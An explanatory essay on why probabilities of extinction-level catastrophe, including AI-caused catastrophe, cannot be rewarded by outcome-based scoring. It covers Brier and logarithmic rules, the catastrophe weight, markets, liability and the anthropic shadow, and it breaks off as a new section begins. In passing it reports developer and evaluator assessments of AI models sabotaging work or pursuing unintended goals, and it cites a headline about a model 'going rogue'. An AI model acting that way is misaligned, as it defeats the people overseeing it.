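# Why forecasts of extinction-level catastrophe cannot be scored by outcomes, and what can replace outcome scoring

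## Risk reports and how forecasts are normally scored

A forecast of catastrophe gives the probability that a disaster will happen within a certain time. Forecasters have published such probabilities for nuclear war, and people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) now publish them for the possibility that AI systems will kill very large numbers of people, or everyone. The usual way to test forecasters is to compare their forecasts with what happened, and the usual way to encourage honest forecasts is to tie money or reputation to that comparison. Neither works well for an event that would end humanity, because it may not happen for decades, or ever, and if it does, nobody will be left to check the forecast or pay the forecaster.

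The problem matters in practice because researchers, legislators and investors want AI developers to tell them how dangerous the developers' products are. The developers know the most about this, but they also have a strong interest in giving a reassuring answer.

### Who asks for numbers

Operators in some other hazardous industries regularly carry out extensive risk assessments. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, gives nuclear power as an example and describes AI risk management as still in its infancy. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) is one attempt to apply an engineering method to AI. Probabilistic risk assessment breaks an accident into a chain of smaller failures, estimates the probability of each and combines them into a probability for the whole accident.

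*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes another way to produce numerical estimates, meant for disasters that have never happened and that analysts may not have thought of. Some people write detailed scenarios of catastrophe. Others, working independently, estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would cause, as insurance underwriters do. The result is a probability distribution over outcomes.

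*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) discusses setting a ceiling on acceptable risk from "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. A company or regulator compares an estimate of a model's risk with the ceiling. The comparison can directly decide whether the model goes ahead, or the estimates can be used indirectly, to work out which capabilities should trigger extra precautions. The case for a ceiling is strongest where a single event could do large-scale harm and there is no downstream developer to hold accountable. The main objection is that the estimates are poor. Few incidents have happened, so the figures rest on modelling and expert judgment, and both do badly with rare, extreme events. The paper also warns that a ceiling gives a company a reason to produce artificially low estimates, since the consequences of a high one are clear in advance.

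American lawmakers have mostly defined catastrophic risk by the size of the harm. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was circulating a draft federal bill. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, it would require developers to test their models and publish the findings, and it would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. California's Senate Bill 53, already law, defines catastrophic risk by similar figures, according to UA.News' *Anthropic proposes blocking AI models if more than 50 people risk dying*, which cites TechCrunch. These figures measure how bad an event would be. The draft bill describes how likely the event must be only with the words "foreseeable" and "imminent".

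### What developers publish

Anthropic's own reports do the same. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of a model acting on goals its makers did not intend and so contributing to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 covered four kinds of catastrophe. It rated the risk from AI that automates research and development as "very low", and the risks from sabotage by Anthropic's own models and from help for people making known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated help with novel chemical or biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The system cards that Anthropic issues with each model concentrate on what the model can do, while the February report also weighs the safeguards.

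Anthropic comes closer to a numerical forecast when it explains that it prioritizes forms of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by a large proportion, for example by 50% or more. But it doesn't give the starting likelihood there, so readers can't calculate how likely a catastrophe would become.

The August edition rated risk in words, not numbers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Readers can tell that the estimate went up, but it could have gone from one in a million to one in a thousand, or from 1% to 5%.

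Verbal grades also make it hard to check how a conclusion follows from the claims that support it. One central claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. The term roughly means that a model has dangerous goals that run through all its behaviour and that its makers have missed. The report grades four supporting claims "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "unlikely". Those grades may justify "very unlikely", but if they were percentages, a critic could combine them, argue about how far the four lines of evidence overlap, and dispute the total.

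Outside reviewers use the same terms. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February rating of "very low" for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, found that the catastrophic risks in the August edition "were low", but that the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic is not the only developer to use verbal criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another that sets its risk thresholds by asking how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a described threat scenario.

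Individuals give numerical risk estimates more readily than companies do. Anthropic's draft share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Both statements appear in *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, a Common Dreams opinion piece that relies on Reuters for the prospectus. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, so its shareholders now also have reason to read these warnings. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the sale as the largest of its kind on record.

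A reasonable argument for leaving the numbers out comes from *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, which holds that estimates of extinction risk present vague intuitions as measurements. Unlike someone quoting odds on a horse race, a government that restricts people's freedom must justify itself, and a probability with no validated method behind it is not a justification. The essay supports forecasting in general, but not extinction estimates. Its argument is a good reason to distrust a bare "10%" but a weaker reason to prefer "low", because that word rests on the same thin evidence and makes it harder to hold its user to a definite claim.

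### What turns a probability into a forecast

A risk report, in the strict sense, is a stated probability that a defined catastrophe will happen by a stated date. The ratings in Anthropic's February summary table include neither a probability nor a date, so they are not risk reports in this sense, despite the document's title. Amodei gives a probability of 25%, but his phrase "really, really badly" does not define an event.

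Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* reports a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) survey in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 categories of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030. The survey defined a catastrophe as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or "civilization-scale" harm, which is far above the Californian threshold and far below extinction. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" for threats to humanity's existence or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. A probability estimated under one of these definitions is of little use for estimating the probability under another.

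The date in a forecast is its horizon, written T. A forecast without a horizon can never be shown to be wrong, because the catastrophe may still happen. Resolution is deciding the outcome of a question under rules fixed beforehand. "Will it rain in London tomorrow?" needs a rule naming a weather station and a minimum amount of rain. A question about whether AI will cause a million deaths would need rules for counting the deaths and for deciding whether AI caused them.

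A forecaster privately believes that an event has probability q and reports a probability p. The report is honest when p equals q. An outsider sees only p, so incentives are needed to keep the report honest. Incentives also affect how much thought goes into q. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that forming an accurate estimate takes effort, and that a person who earns the same whatever the answer has no financial reason to make that effort.

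### Calibration and scoring rules

The oldest check on a forecaster is calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which she gave a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many resolved forecasts, because a single wet day is almost no evidence about whether 30% was right. A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing wet days from dry ones, by forecasting 30% every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days.

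A scoring rule gives a penalty or payment to each forecast separately. The best known is the Brier score. Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The penalty is then

(x − p)²

and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 30%, so q = 0.3. If she reports 30%, she has a 0.3 chance of a penalty of 0.7² = 0.49 and a 0.7 chance of a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09. Her expected penalty is 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21. If she shades her report down to 10%, she stands to pay 0.81 if it rains and 0.01 if it stays dry, which comes to 0.243 + 0.007 = 0.25. By her own lights, the dishonest report costs her more.

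The same holds for any belief and any report. Multiplying out the expected penalty gives

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term reflects her uncertainty about the future, and she cannot reduce it by changing her forecast. The second is the squared difference between the probability she states and the one she believes, and it is zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

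Some sensible-looking formulas lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between x and p, without the square, an honest report of 30% would have an average penalty of 0.42, and a report of zero would have an average penalty of 0.30. The forecaster would do best to report zero for every unlikely event. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) proved that the rule then in use on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was not proper. In some situations, a forecaster with correct beliefs could expect a better score by entering a much higher probability than she held. They also found that tournaments on another site, Metaculus, paid only the top few places, which gave people a reason to distort their reports to finish high.

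The Brier score rewards knowledge as well as honesty. Take two forecasters in the town where it rains on 30% of days. The first always says 30% and averages 0.21. The second can predict rain well enough to say 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains at those rates. Both are calibrated, but the second averages 0.09. Sempere and Lawsen show in detail that forecasters who choose their own questions and want a low average therefore have a reason to avoid uncertain ones. The second forecaster would expect to raise her average by answering a question whose true probability she knew to be 30%, since even a perfect answer scores 0.21 on average.

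The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not, where ln is the natural logarithm. For the rain forecast, the expected penalty is 0.61 for the honest report and 0.76 for the report of 10%. The two rules treat rare events differently. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 1% chance but reports 0.1%, a tenfold understatement. Her expected Brier penalty rises by less than 1%, from 0.0099 to just under 0.01, while her expected logarithmic penalty rises by about a quarter, from 0.056 to 0.070. If she reports zero and the event happens, the Brier penalty is 1 and the logarithmic penalty is infinite. So although the Brier score is proper, it gives forecasters only a weak incentive to report the right order of magnitude for events that everyone agrees are improbable.

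### Prediction markets

A prediction market achieves a similar result through trading. It sells a share that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A trader who believes the chance of rain is 40% expects to gain 10 cents on each share she buys at 30 cents. Her buying pushes the price up, while traders who think the price is too high sell and push it down. The price at which trading settles is a rough summary of what the traders believe, weighted by how much money each is willing to risk. But it can be misleading for a while. Sempere and Lawsen cite a dubious 2017 poll that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow. The day after it came out, a PredictIt share in her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 and ended the day at 70.

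### The two conditions

For questions whose answers eventually become known, Lehmann considers bets and proper scoring rules better than any scheme that compares reporters with one another, because honesty is then the best strategy whatever others report. This advantage depends on two conditions, which apply to both scores and market shares.

The question must have a chance of resolving while the reporter can still receive the reward and still cares about it, but resolution need not be certain. Lehmann notes that a proper rule stays proper when every payment shrinks by the same factor, so a funder could ask for forecasts on whether ten studies would replicate and then repeat only one, picked at random. In the rain example, a one-in-ten chance of a check reduces the expected penalties from 0.21 and 0.25 to 0.021 and 0.025, and the honest report still has the lower expected penalty. The chance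 of a check must be the same whether or not it rains.

The payment must also be worth the same to the reporter however the question resolves. In the calculations above, equal penalties on wet and dry days are equally unwelcome, and the reporter cares only about her average result. A reporter who dislikes risk may move her report towards 50% to narrow the gap between her best and worst results, and economists have designed adjusted scoring rules for such people. A forecast of rain tomorrow easily meets both conditions, because the answer is known by the following midnight and a dollar is worth the same whether or not it rains.

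## Why zero is the best report when the catastrophe cancels the payment

A forecast of human extinction cannot meet the condition that the payment be worth the same however the question resolves, because nobody can collect it if extinction happens. In Lehmann's example, a manager asks a forecaster for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to reward her for accuracy once the quarter is over. A bankrupt firm will not pay her, and if the firm survives, the most accurate forecast was zero. She therefore has a strong incentive to report zero whatever the true risk.

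Lehmann puts global catastrophes in the same class as the bankruptcy example. An expert who estimates the chance that a pandemic will cause a major catastrophe has little use for a reward that arrives after the catastrophe. Lehmann distinguishes this from ordinary long-term forecasting, where the reporter may die of old age before the answer is known. A reporter who will be dead by then loses the reward whatever the outcome, so she has no reason to work on her answer, but also no reason to prefer one answer to another. In the bankruptcy example, she loses the reward under only one outcome, which pulls her report towards the other.

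### How the best report depends on the weight

The calculation for the rain forecast needs one new quantity. The catastrophe weight, λ, is how much a payoff received after the event is worth to the reporter, relative to the same payoff if the event does not happen. For rain, λ is 1. For a terminal catastrophe, meaning one after which nobody can pay, collect or judge, λ is 0. Under the Brier score, a reporter who believes q and states p expects a loss of

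(1 − q)p² + λq(1 − p)²

Here p² is her penalty if nothing happens and (1 − p)² is her penalty if the catastrophe happens. Raising p increases her loss if nothing happens and reduces it if the catastrophe happens. Her best report is the point where a small change in p makes these two effects cancel:

2(1 − q)p − 2λq(1 − p) = 0

Solving for p gives

p = λq / (1 − q + λq)

Suppose she believes the catastrophe has a 10% chance. With λ = 1, her best report is 0.1 divided by 0.9 + 0.1, or 10%, which matches her belief. With λ = 0.1, it is 0.01 divided by 0.91, or about 1.1%. With λ = 0, it is zero, and it would still be zero if she believed the chance was 60%.

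The result is simpler in odds. The reporter's best report is the odds she believes multiplied by λ. With a weight of 0.1, a belief of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, becomes a report of 1 to 90, which is the 1.1% above. When the probability is small, her best report is roughly λ times her belief.

The gain from reporting zero can be small. Suppose the questioner promises to pay $1,000 after the horizon, minus $1,000 times the Brier penalty. If λ is 0, a reporter who honestly says 10% gets $10 less than if she had said zero, provided there is no catastrophe. She thinks that is 90% likely, so she loses $9 on average by being honest. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) points to research showing that people strongly prefer to be honest, and to look honest, and will often forgo some money for it. Plenty of reporters might forgo $9, but the questioner would then be relying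 on their honesty while paying them more to report zero.

### Why a different scoring rule does not help

The Brier score is one proper rule among many, and a questioner might look for a better one. Write S₀(p) for the penalty under some other rule if the catastrophe does not happen, and S₁(p) for the penalty if it does. The reporter's expected loss is

(1 − q)S₀(p) + λqS₁(p)

Dividing the whole expression by 1 − q + λq, which does not depend on p, leaves her best report unchanged. The weights on the two penalties then add up to 1, so the expression is now the expected loss of someone with no distortion who believes the probability is λq / (1 − q + λq). Under any strictly proper rule, that person's best report is her belief, so the distorted reporter will also state λq / (1 − q + λq). If λ is 0, she will state zero.

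The statistician Dennis Lindley published a lemma in 1982 that leads to the same place from the other direction, and Hoga and Lehmann apply it to forecasters who value early rewards above late ones. At the reporter's best report, a small change in p gains her nothing. An observer who knows how steeply each penalty changes at that point can therefore work out what she believes:

q = S₀′(p) / (S₀′(p) − S₁′(p))

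The mark ′ stands for the rate at which the penalty changes as p rises. For the ordinary Brier score, the right-hand side is 2p / (2p + 2(1 − p)), which equals p, so belief and report agree. If the reporter counts the catastrophe penalty at only λ times its size, the right-hand side becomes p / (p + λ(1 − p)). This equals p only when λ is 1, for any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Hoga and Lehmann add that the argument extends to any number of outcomes and dates. It requires only that the weight differ between at least two outcomes.

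The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a report of zero if the catastrophe happens. If that penalty carries any weight for the reporter, however small, she will report a number above zero. If it carries no weight, the logarithmic score, which normally gives a stronger incentive than the Brier score to be accurate about rare events, gives a stronger incentive to report zero. For a belief of 1%, an honest report has an expected penalty of about 0.0001 under the Brier score and about 0.01 under the logarithmic score, a hundred times as much, and she can avoid either penalty by reporting zero.

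Some scoring rules that economists designed for people who dislike risk pay in lottery tickets, so a better forecast raises the chance of winning a fixed prize. These rules remove the effect of risk aversion, but after extinction a prize is as useless as cash.

### Why the questioner cannot correct the report

If the questioner knew λ, she could correct the distortion by multiplying all payoffs after the catastrophe by 1/λ. A reporter with a weight of 0.1 would then face a penalty ten times as large, which he would count as the original penalty at full value. Or she could leave the payments unchanged and use the formula from Lindley's lemma to calculate the belief from the report. The table shows what people with different weights would report if they all believed the probability was 10%, and which beliefs could produce a report of 1%.

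| Catastrophe weight λ | Best report for a belief of 10% | Belief behind a report of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.11% | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | none: nobody reports 1% |

If a questioner doesn't know the weight, a report of 1% could come from someone who thinks the catastrophe almost impossible or from someone who thinks it as likely as not. When the weight is zero, both remedies fail even if she knows it. Increasing the payment doesn't help because any multiple of it is still worthless, and she can't infer beliefs from the reports because everyone reports zero.

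In practice she does not know the weight, which varies from person to person and depends on much besides the payment. The book chapter *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* shows that an expert's answers can also reflect her other stakes in the event. Suppose two experts agree that a disaster has a 10% chance. One expects to survive it but lose her savings, so $1,000 afterwards would be worth far more to her than $1,000 today. The other expects to die in it. Under the same scoring rule, the first should report more than 10% and the second should report zero.

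Asking experts for their weights does not solve the problem, because an expert with reason to misstate the probability can misstate the weight too. Hoga and Lehmann face the same difficulty with impatient forecasters. Raising later rewards to compensate requires knowing each forecaster's discount rate, and correcting the forecasts afterwards requires knowing exactly how forecasters misreport.

### Any payment that depends on survival

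Proper scoring rules are only one family of payments, so a questioner could still hope that some stranger formula would work. Suppose she may choose any formula she likes, on two conditions: money changes hands only after the horizon, and only if the world survives. Let f(p) be what she pays for a report of p. The reporter's expected pay is

(1 − q)f(p)

The reporter chooses p, and her belief q only multiplies the expected pay for every possible report by the same factor, 1 − q. The best report is therefore the p that maximizes f(p), whether she gives extinction a 1% chance or a 60% chance.

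No payment formula f makes the best report depend on what the forecaster believes. The Brier score pays most for a report of zero, so everyone would report zero. If the questioner wrote a formula that paid most for 5%, everyone would report 5%. A flat fee would remove the reason to lie, but also the financial reason to work on the answer. Making f negative, so that she fines people instead of paying them, doesn't change this.

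Belief can still affect whether someone takes part. Suppose an estimate takes $50 worth of work now and earns a flat $100 after the horizon. Someone who believes that extinction has a 1% chance expects $99 and accepts. Someone who believes 60% expects $40 and declines. The questioner would collect estimates mainly from people who think the risk is low, so the average would look reassuring even if every participant answered honestly.

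The argument has limits. In the same example, a person's choice between money now and money after the horizon does depend on q, which is why some proposals pay before the event. The argument also does not cover payments that depend on something other than the report, such as other people's reports or smaller events that survivors can observe. These payments give the reporter an incentive to be right about those other things, so the questioner has to show that those things are a good guide to the catastrophe.

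### Markets, liability and reputation

A prediction market fails for the same reason as a scoring rule. A share that pays $1 if humanity becomes extinct is worthless even to a trader who is sure of extinction. A share that pays $1 if humanity survives pays out in every world where the trader can spend the money. If her cash would otherwise sit in an account until the market resolves, she gains by buying the share at any price below $1, however likely she thinks extinction is. Traders like her push the price to $1, which appears to imply that the probability of extinction is zero.

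For a catastrophe that some traders survive, the market price is wrong by the same amount as the score. A trader who buys a "yes" share at price m gains 1 − m if the event happens and loses m if it does not. She buys as long as

λq(1 − m) > (1 − q)m

and stops when m reaches λq / (1 − q + λq). If every trader believed 10% and had a weight of 0.1, the share would trade at about 1.1 cents.

Liability law is supposed to make companies careful without requiring forecasts. If a company has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage and expects to pay for all of it, its expected cost is $10 billion, so it has that much reason to prevent the accident. If the accident would cause extinction, the expected cost is zero, because no one would be left to sue or pay. Liability also weakens for smaller catastrophes, since a company cannot pay more than it owns. If the company in this example had $100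 billion in assets, it would pay at most a tenth of the damage, and its expected cost would fall to $1 billion.

Fines for understating a risk have the same problem. A regulator could announce a huge fine for any developer that reports a 0.1% risk and then causes the catastrophe. But nobody could collect the fine after a terminal catastrophe, and if no catastrophe happened, the low report would look right. A regulator can still punish a developer for hiding a test result, because that is an offence whether or not the catastrophe happens.

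In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) treats missing deterrence as part of a wider pattern of neglect. In a "tragedy of the commons", many people each have a reason to deplete a shared resource, such as a fishing ground, and societies can overcome the problem by learning from experience. Wiener's "uncommons" are rare catastrophic risks, which people misjudge and mismanage for psychological and political reasons. Liability also depends on experience. Factory owners learn what an explosion costs when another factory is sued over one. No one will ever sue over an extinction, so companies will have no earlier case to learn from.

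One alternative is to charge developers beforehand. A commenter on *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* objected that if a central authority sets the payments and guarantees them whatever the outcome, the payments are a poor way to discover the price of the risk.

Forecasters often care more about being right than about prizes, but extinction would cancel the reputational reward too, because nobody would be left to congratulate those who saw it coming. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten raised this problem about a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and proven forecasters for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The organisers had put most of the prize money on arguments that persuaded other participants, predictions of intermediate steps such as a small pandemic, and guesses about what other people would forecast.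 For the extinction question itself, they relied largely on people with good track records to give their honest impressions. The blog's author considered that reasonable, arguing that sensible people with no incentive either way can simply be honest.

### Disasters that leave survivors

Most of the catastrophes described in bills and surveys would leave most people alive, so their weights λ are well above zero. A reporter's λ depends on her chance of being alive to collect, the chance that the payer can still pay, and what money will buy afterward. A disaster that killed half the population and left money worth a fifth as much to the survivors would have a weight of 0.1 if survivors were certain to be paid.

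How far the report falls below the belief depends on how the question defines the catastrophe. The 2022 tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Suppose only the reporter's own survival mattered, and she had an average chance of surviving. An event that killed 10% of people would have a weight of 0.9, and a belief of 10% would produce a report of 9.1%, so the payment would work tolerably. An event that left 5,000 people out of eight billion would have a weight below one in a million, and the same belief would produce a report below one in ten million, so the payment would be useless for the extinction question.

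A questioner may also want a whole distribution of outcomes. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) draws on an earlier proof to give the general rule that the best report assigns each outcome a probability proportional to the reporter's belief times the weight of that outcome. Suppose a reporter believes there is a 90% chance of no disaster, a 9% chance of a disaster that she and the payer would both survive, and a 1% chance of extinction. If the weights are 1, 1 and 0, she drops the 1% and scales up the rest, so she reports 90.9%, 9.1% and zero. Her report looks like a careful estimate of the smaller disaster, and nothing in it shows that she left out a 1% chance of extinction.

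### When failing to warn costs more

λ can be above 1 for a disaster that leaves society intact and looking for someone to blame. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, prosecutors put a group of seismologists on trial for failing to warn the public. In October 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later but upheld a reduced two-year sentence for the official. Seismologists who watched this had good reason to think that they would be punished far more for a missed earthquake than for a false alarm. If λ is 10, someone who believes that an earthquake has a 10% chance does best to report 53%.

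Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. The public tends to examine forecasts only after a disaster. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, for example, economists who had predicted the crash gained a reputation for superior judgment. If nobody ever checks the forecasts for quiet years, the weight on a catastrophe is in effect infinite, and the best report is 100%. A forecaster who always predicts calamity then looks better than a skilled one. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop where people ask whether the forecast predicted the rush after strawberries sell out by midday. Even a well-calibrated forecast looks too low if the shop reviews it only on the days when the strawberries run out.

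Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated observations from a bell curve centred on zero. One forecaster knew part of what determined each observation and used that knowledge perfectly. A second knew nothing and always forecast zero. A third, the "extremist", knew as much as the first but always added 2.5 to the forecast, a large error on this scale. Over all the observations, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the perfect forecaster, 0.99 for the ignorant one and 6.96 for the extremist. Over the largest 5% of observations, the extremist had the lowest error, at 1.61, against 2.12 for the perfect forecaster and 4.30 for the ignorant one. The extremist also went from last to first when the forecasts were full probability distributions scored with the logarithmic score.

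The reversal occurred only when the observations were hard to predict. When the perfect forecaster knew most of what determined the outcome, she beat the extremist on the extreme cases too. Forecasters predict catastrophes badly, so this exception probably doesn't apply to them.

For ordinary disasters such as floods, an evaluator can solve this problem by asking for the probability that a river will rise above one metre, two metres, three metres and so on. The evaluator then scores every probability whether or not a flood happens, giving more weight to the higher levels. This emphasises extreme events and keeps the scoring rule proper. When Lerch and colleagues scored their simulation this way, the perfect forecaster received a penalty of 0.018 and the extremist received 0.575. The method cannot extend to extinction because an evaluator must be there to score the forecasts after the worst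 outcomes as well as the mild ones.

Hoga and Lehmann argue that prudence doesn't justify exaggerated warnings, because a cautious decision-maker can take the safe option on the basis of an unbiased estimate. They find it more plausible that experts overestimate risks to protect their own reputations, which suffer more from an unexpected failure than from an undue warning.

An expert may have an incentive to overstate one risk and understate another in the same survey. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance of an accident that kills thousands and a 1% chance of extinction. If the public would blame her for missing the accident, so that her weight for it is 3, her best report for the accident is 25%. Her best report for extinction is zero. A government that divided its safety budget in proportion to her reports would spend too much on the accident and nothing on extinction.

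## What years without a catastrophe can show

Anyone who reviews a forecast of human extinction can only look back on years without one. Those years are weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy, and only centuries of them would be substantial evidence.

### Dated and undated forecasts

An undated forecast, such as "AI will eventually destroy humanity", can never turn out false. A dated one, such as "AI will destroy humanity by 2100", can resolve "yes" at any time before its deadline but "no" only at the deadline. Nobody would be left to record a "yes" to extinction, so the only result anyone can record is a "no" at the deadline.

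Even a "no" is only weak evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 and another gives 1%. If humanity survives, the first gave a probability of 90% to what happened and the second 99%, so the result favours the second by a factor of only 1.1.

Reviewers can start checking a forecast before its end date if the forecaster states a hazard, h, which is the probability per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard, the probability of the event within n years is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. A 10% chance over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 is about 0.14% per year. If the forecaster learns nothing new about the hazard, she should lower her forecast as 2100 approaches, to about 5% by 2063. If she instead issues a fresh forecast for "the next twenty years" every year, reviewers who look only at the latest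 one will never show her to be wrong.

### How slowly quiet years count

Suppose a developer reports a hazard of 1 in 10,000 per year and the truth is 1 in 100. A quiet year has a probability of 0.9999 according to the report and 0.99 in fact. Each quiet year therefore favours the report, which is wrong by a factor of 100, but it does so by a factor of only 0.9999 / 0.99, or 1.01. The number of quiet years needed to reach odds of 20 to 1 is

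n = ln 20 / ln(0.9999 / 0.99) ≈ 301

Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would give the report a probability of about 52% after ten quiet years.

If the hazard were 1 in 100 per year, the chance of getting through the 300 years without a catastrophe would be about 5%. A catastrophe that left survivors would count against the report by a factor of 100, far more than the quiet years before it were likely to have counted in its favour. After an extinction, nobody would be left to make that correction.

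Quiet years are also slow to discredit people who exaggerate the risk. If the true annual risk is 1 in 10,000 and a critic says 1 in 100, it again takes about 300 quiet years to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the critic, and few critics or executives stay in their posts for even ten. The table gives the wait for other pairs of estimates.

| Lower estimate (per year) | Higher estimate (per year) | Factor by which a quiet year favours the lower | Quiet years needed for 20 to 1 |
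|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.10 | 31 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1.01 | 301 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0009 | about 3,300 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.0001 | about 30,000 |

The number of quiet years needed to discredit the higher of two annual risk estimates is roughly three divided by that estimate. Quiet years can therefore discredit a very alarming forecast within a career, but they can't distinguish between two small risks in that time, even when one is a hundred times the other. The formula assumes that the annual risk stays the same. When a technology changes every year, quiet years with the old versions are even weaker evidence about the newest one.

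### Whether survivors can learn from survival

A very long record without a catastrophe can be strong evidence that the risk is low. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated the natural risk of human extinction from the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived. According to *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024), that record supports a hazard of 1 in 100 million per year a million times more strongly than a hazard of 1 in 14,000 per year. But the three researchers worried that the inference might be invalid, because no human could have observed a record in which humans died out.

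Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom named this worry in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). The "shadow" is the set of histories that would have left no observers. In their supervolcano example, each period has a 50% chance of an eruption, and life has a 10% chance of surviving one. Of 100 planets, on average 50 have a quiet period, 5 have an eruption and survive it, and 45 lose all life. Geologists on the 55 surviving planets find an eruption on 1 planet in 11. The true rate is 1 in 2, so their records understate it by a factor of 5.5. If every eruption were fatal to all life, survivors would find no eruptions whatever the true rate, and the paper concludes that nobody should trust historical estimates of how often such events happen.

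Thomas accepts the figure of 1 in 11 but thinks the conclusion ignores the evidence that life survived. Suppose life has lasted eleven periods, the geological record contains one eruption, and a geologist wants to know whether the true rate is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11 per period. Among planets where life survived, a record with exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as likely if the rate is 1 in 2, which is the effect that worries the other side. But life is 281 times as likely to have survived all eleven periods if the rate is 1 in 11. Together, these facts favour 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1. The geologist should therefore believe the rate in the record, as she would if she had tossed a coin eleven times and seen one head.

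Thomas also imagines two observers, Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill would exist whatever happened on Earth, so when she learns that life there has lasted a long time, she has an obvious reason to think that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack can know everything about Earth's history that Jill knows. Their knowledge differs only in that each knows which of the two they are, which is not evidence about volcanoes. So Jack should reach the same conclusion.

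A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from the fact that none has had a fatal heart attack, because of survivorship bias. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all ten had reached 100, he would have learned a great deal. Thomas points out that humanity's position isn't exactly like either case, so neither can settle what years without a catastrophe show.

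His argument rests on a disputed premise, that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. Some theories of how to reason about one's own existence reject it. An online essay, *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, argues that the shadow disappears under both standard theories. One treats an observer as a random draw from everyone who actually exists, and the other favours hypotheses under which more observers exist. In the essay's example, a cold war has a 99% chance of causing extinction in a dangerous kind of world and a 10% chance in a safer kind. On an ordinary calculation, people who survive such a war should multiply their odds of being in the safer kind by 90, whereas the shadow argument implies that they should not change their odds at all.

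If the shadow argument is right, a quiet year multiplies the odds that a hazard is low by exactly 1 when the hazard would kill everyone, so even 200,000 quiet years are no evidence. Turchin (2022) accepts the argument in *A Pin and a Balloon* and concludes that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue and that small human actions could set it off. Thomas has the better case, mainly because it is hard to say what Jill knows about volcanoes that Jack does not. Who is right matters a great deal for asteroids and supervolcanoes. For a new technology with a hazard of 1 in 100 a year, ten quiet years multiply the odds by 1.1 if Thomas is right and by 1 if he is wrong, so a regulator learns very little either way.

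Thomas's reply also does not restore the forecaster's incentive to report honestly. An observer may properly treat survival as evidence of low risk, but anyone who reviews a forecast will find that no extinction has occurred. A forecaster who is paid for accuracy after the forecast period ends therefore still does best by reporting a probability of zero.

### Tests that an ignorant expert can pass

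A regulator who can't wait 300 years might ask the expert for many forecasts of ordinary events and see how they turn out. Economists and statisticians have found that this often would not expose someone who knows nothing but wants to look like an expert.

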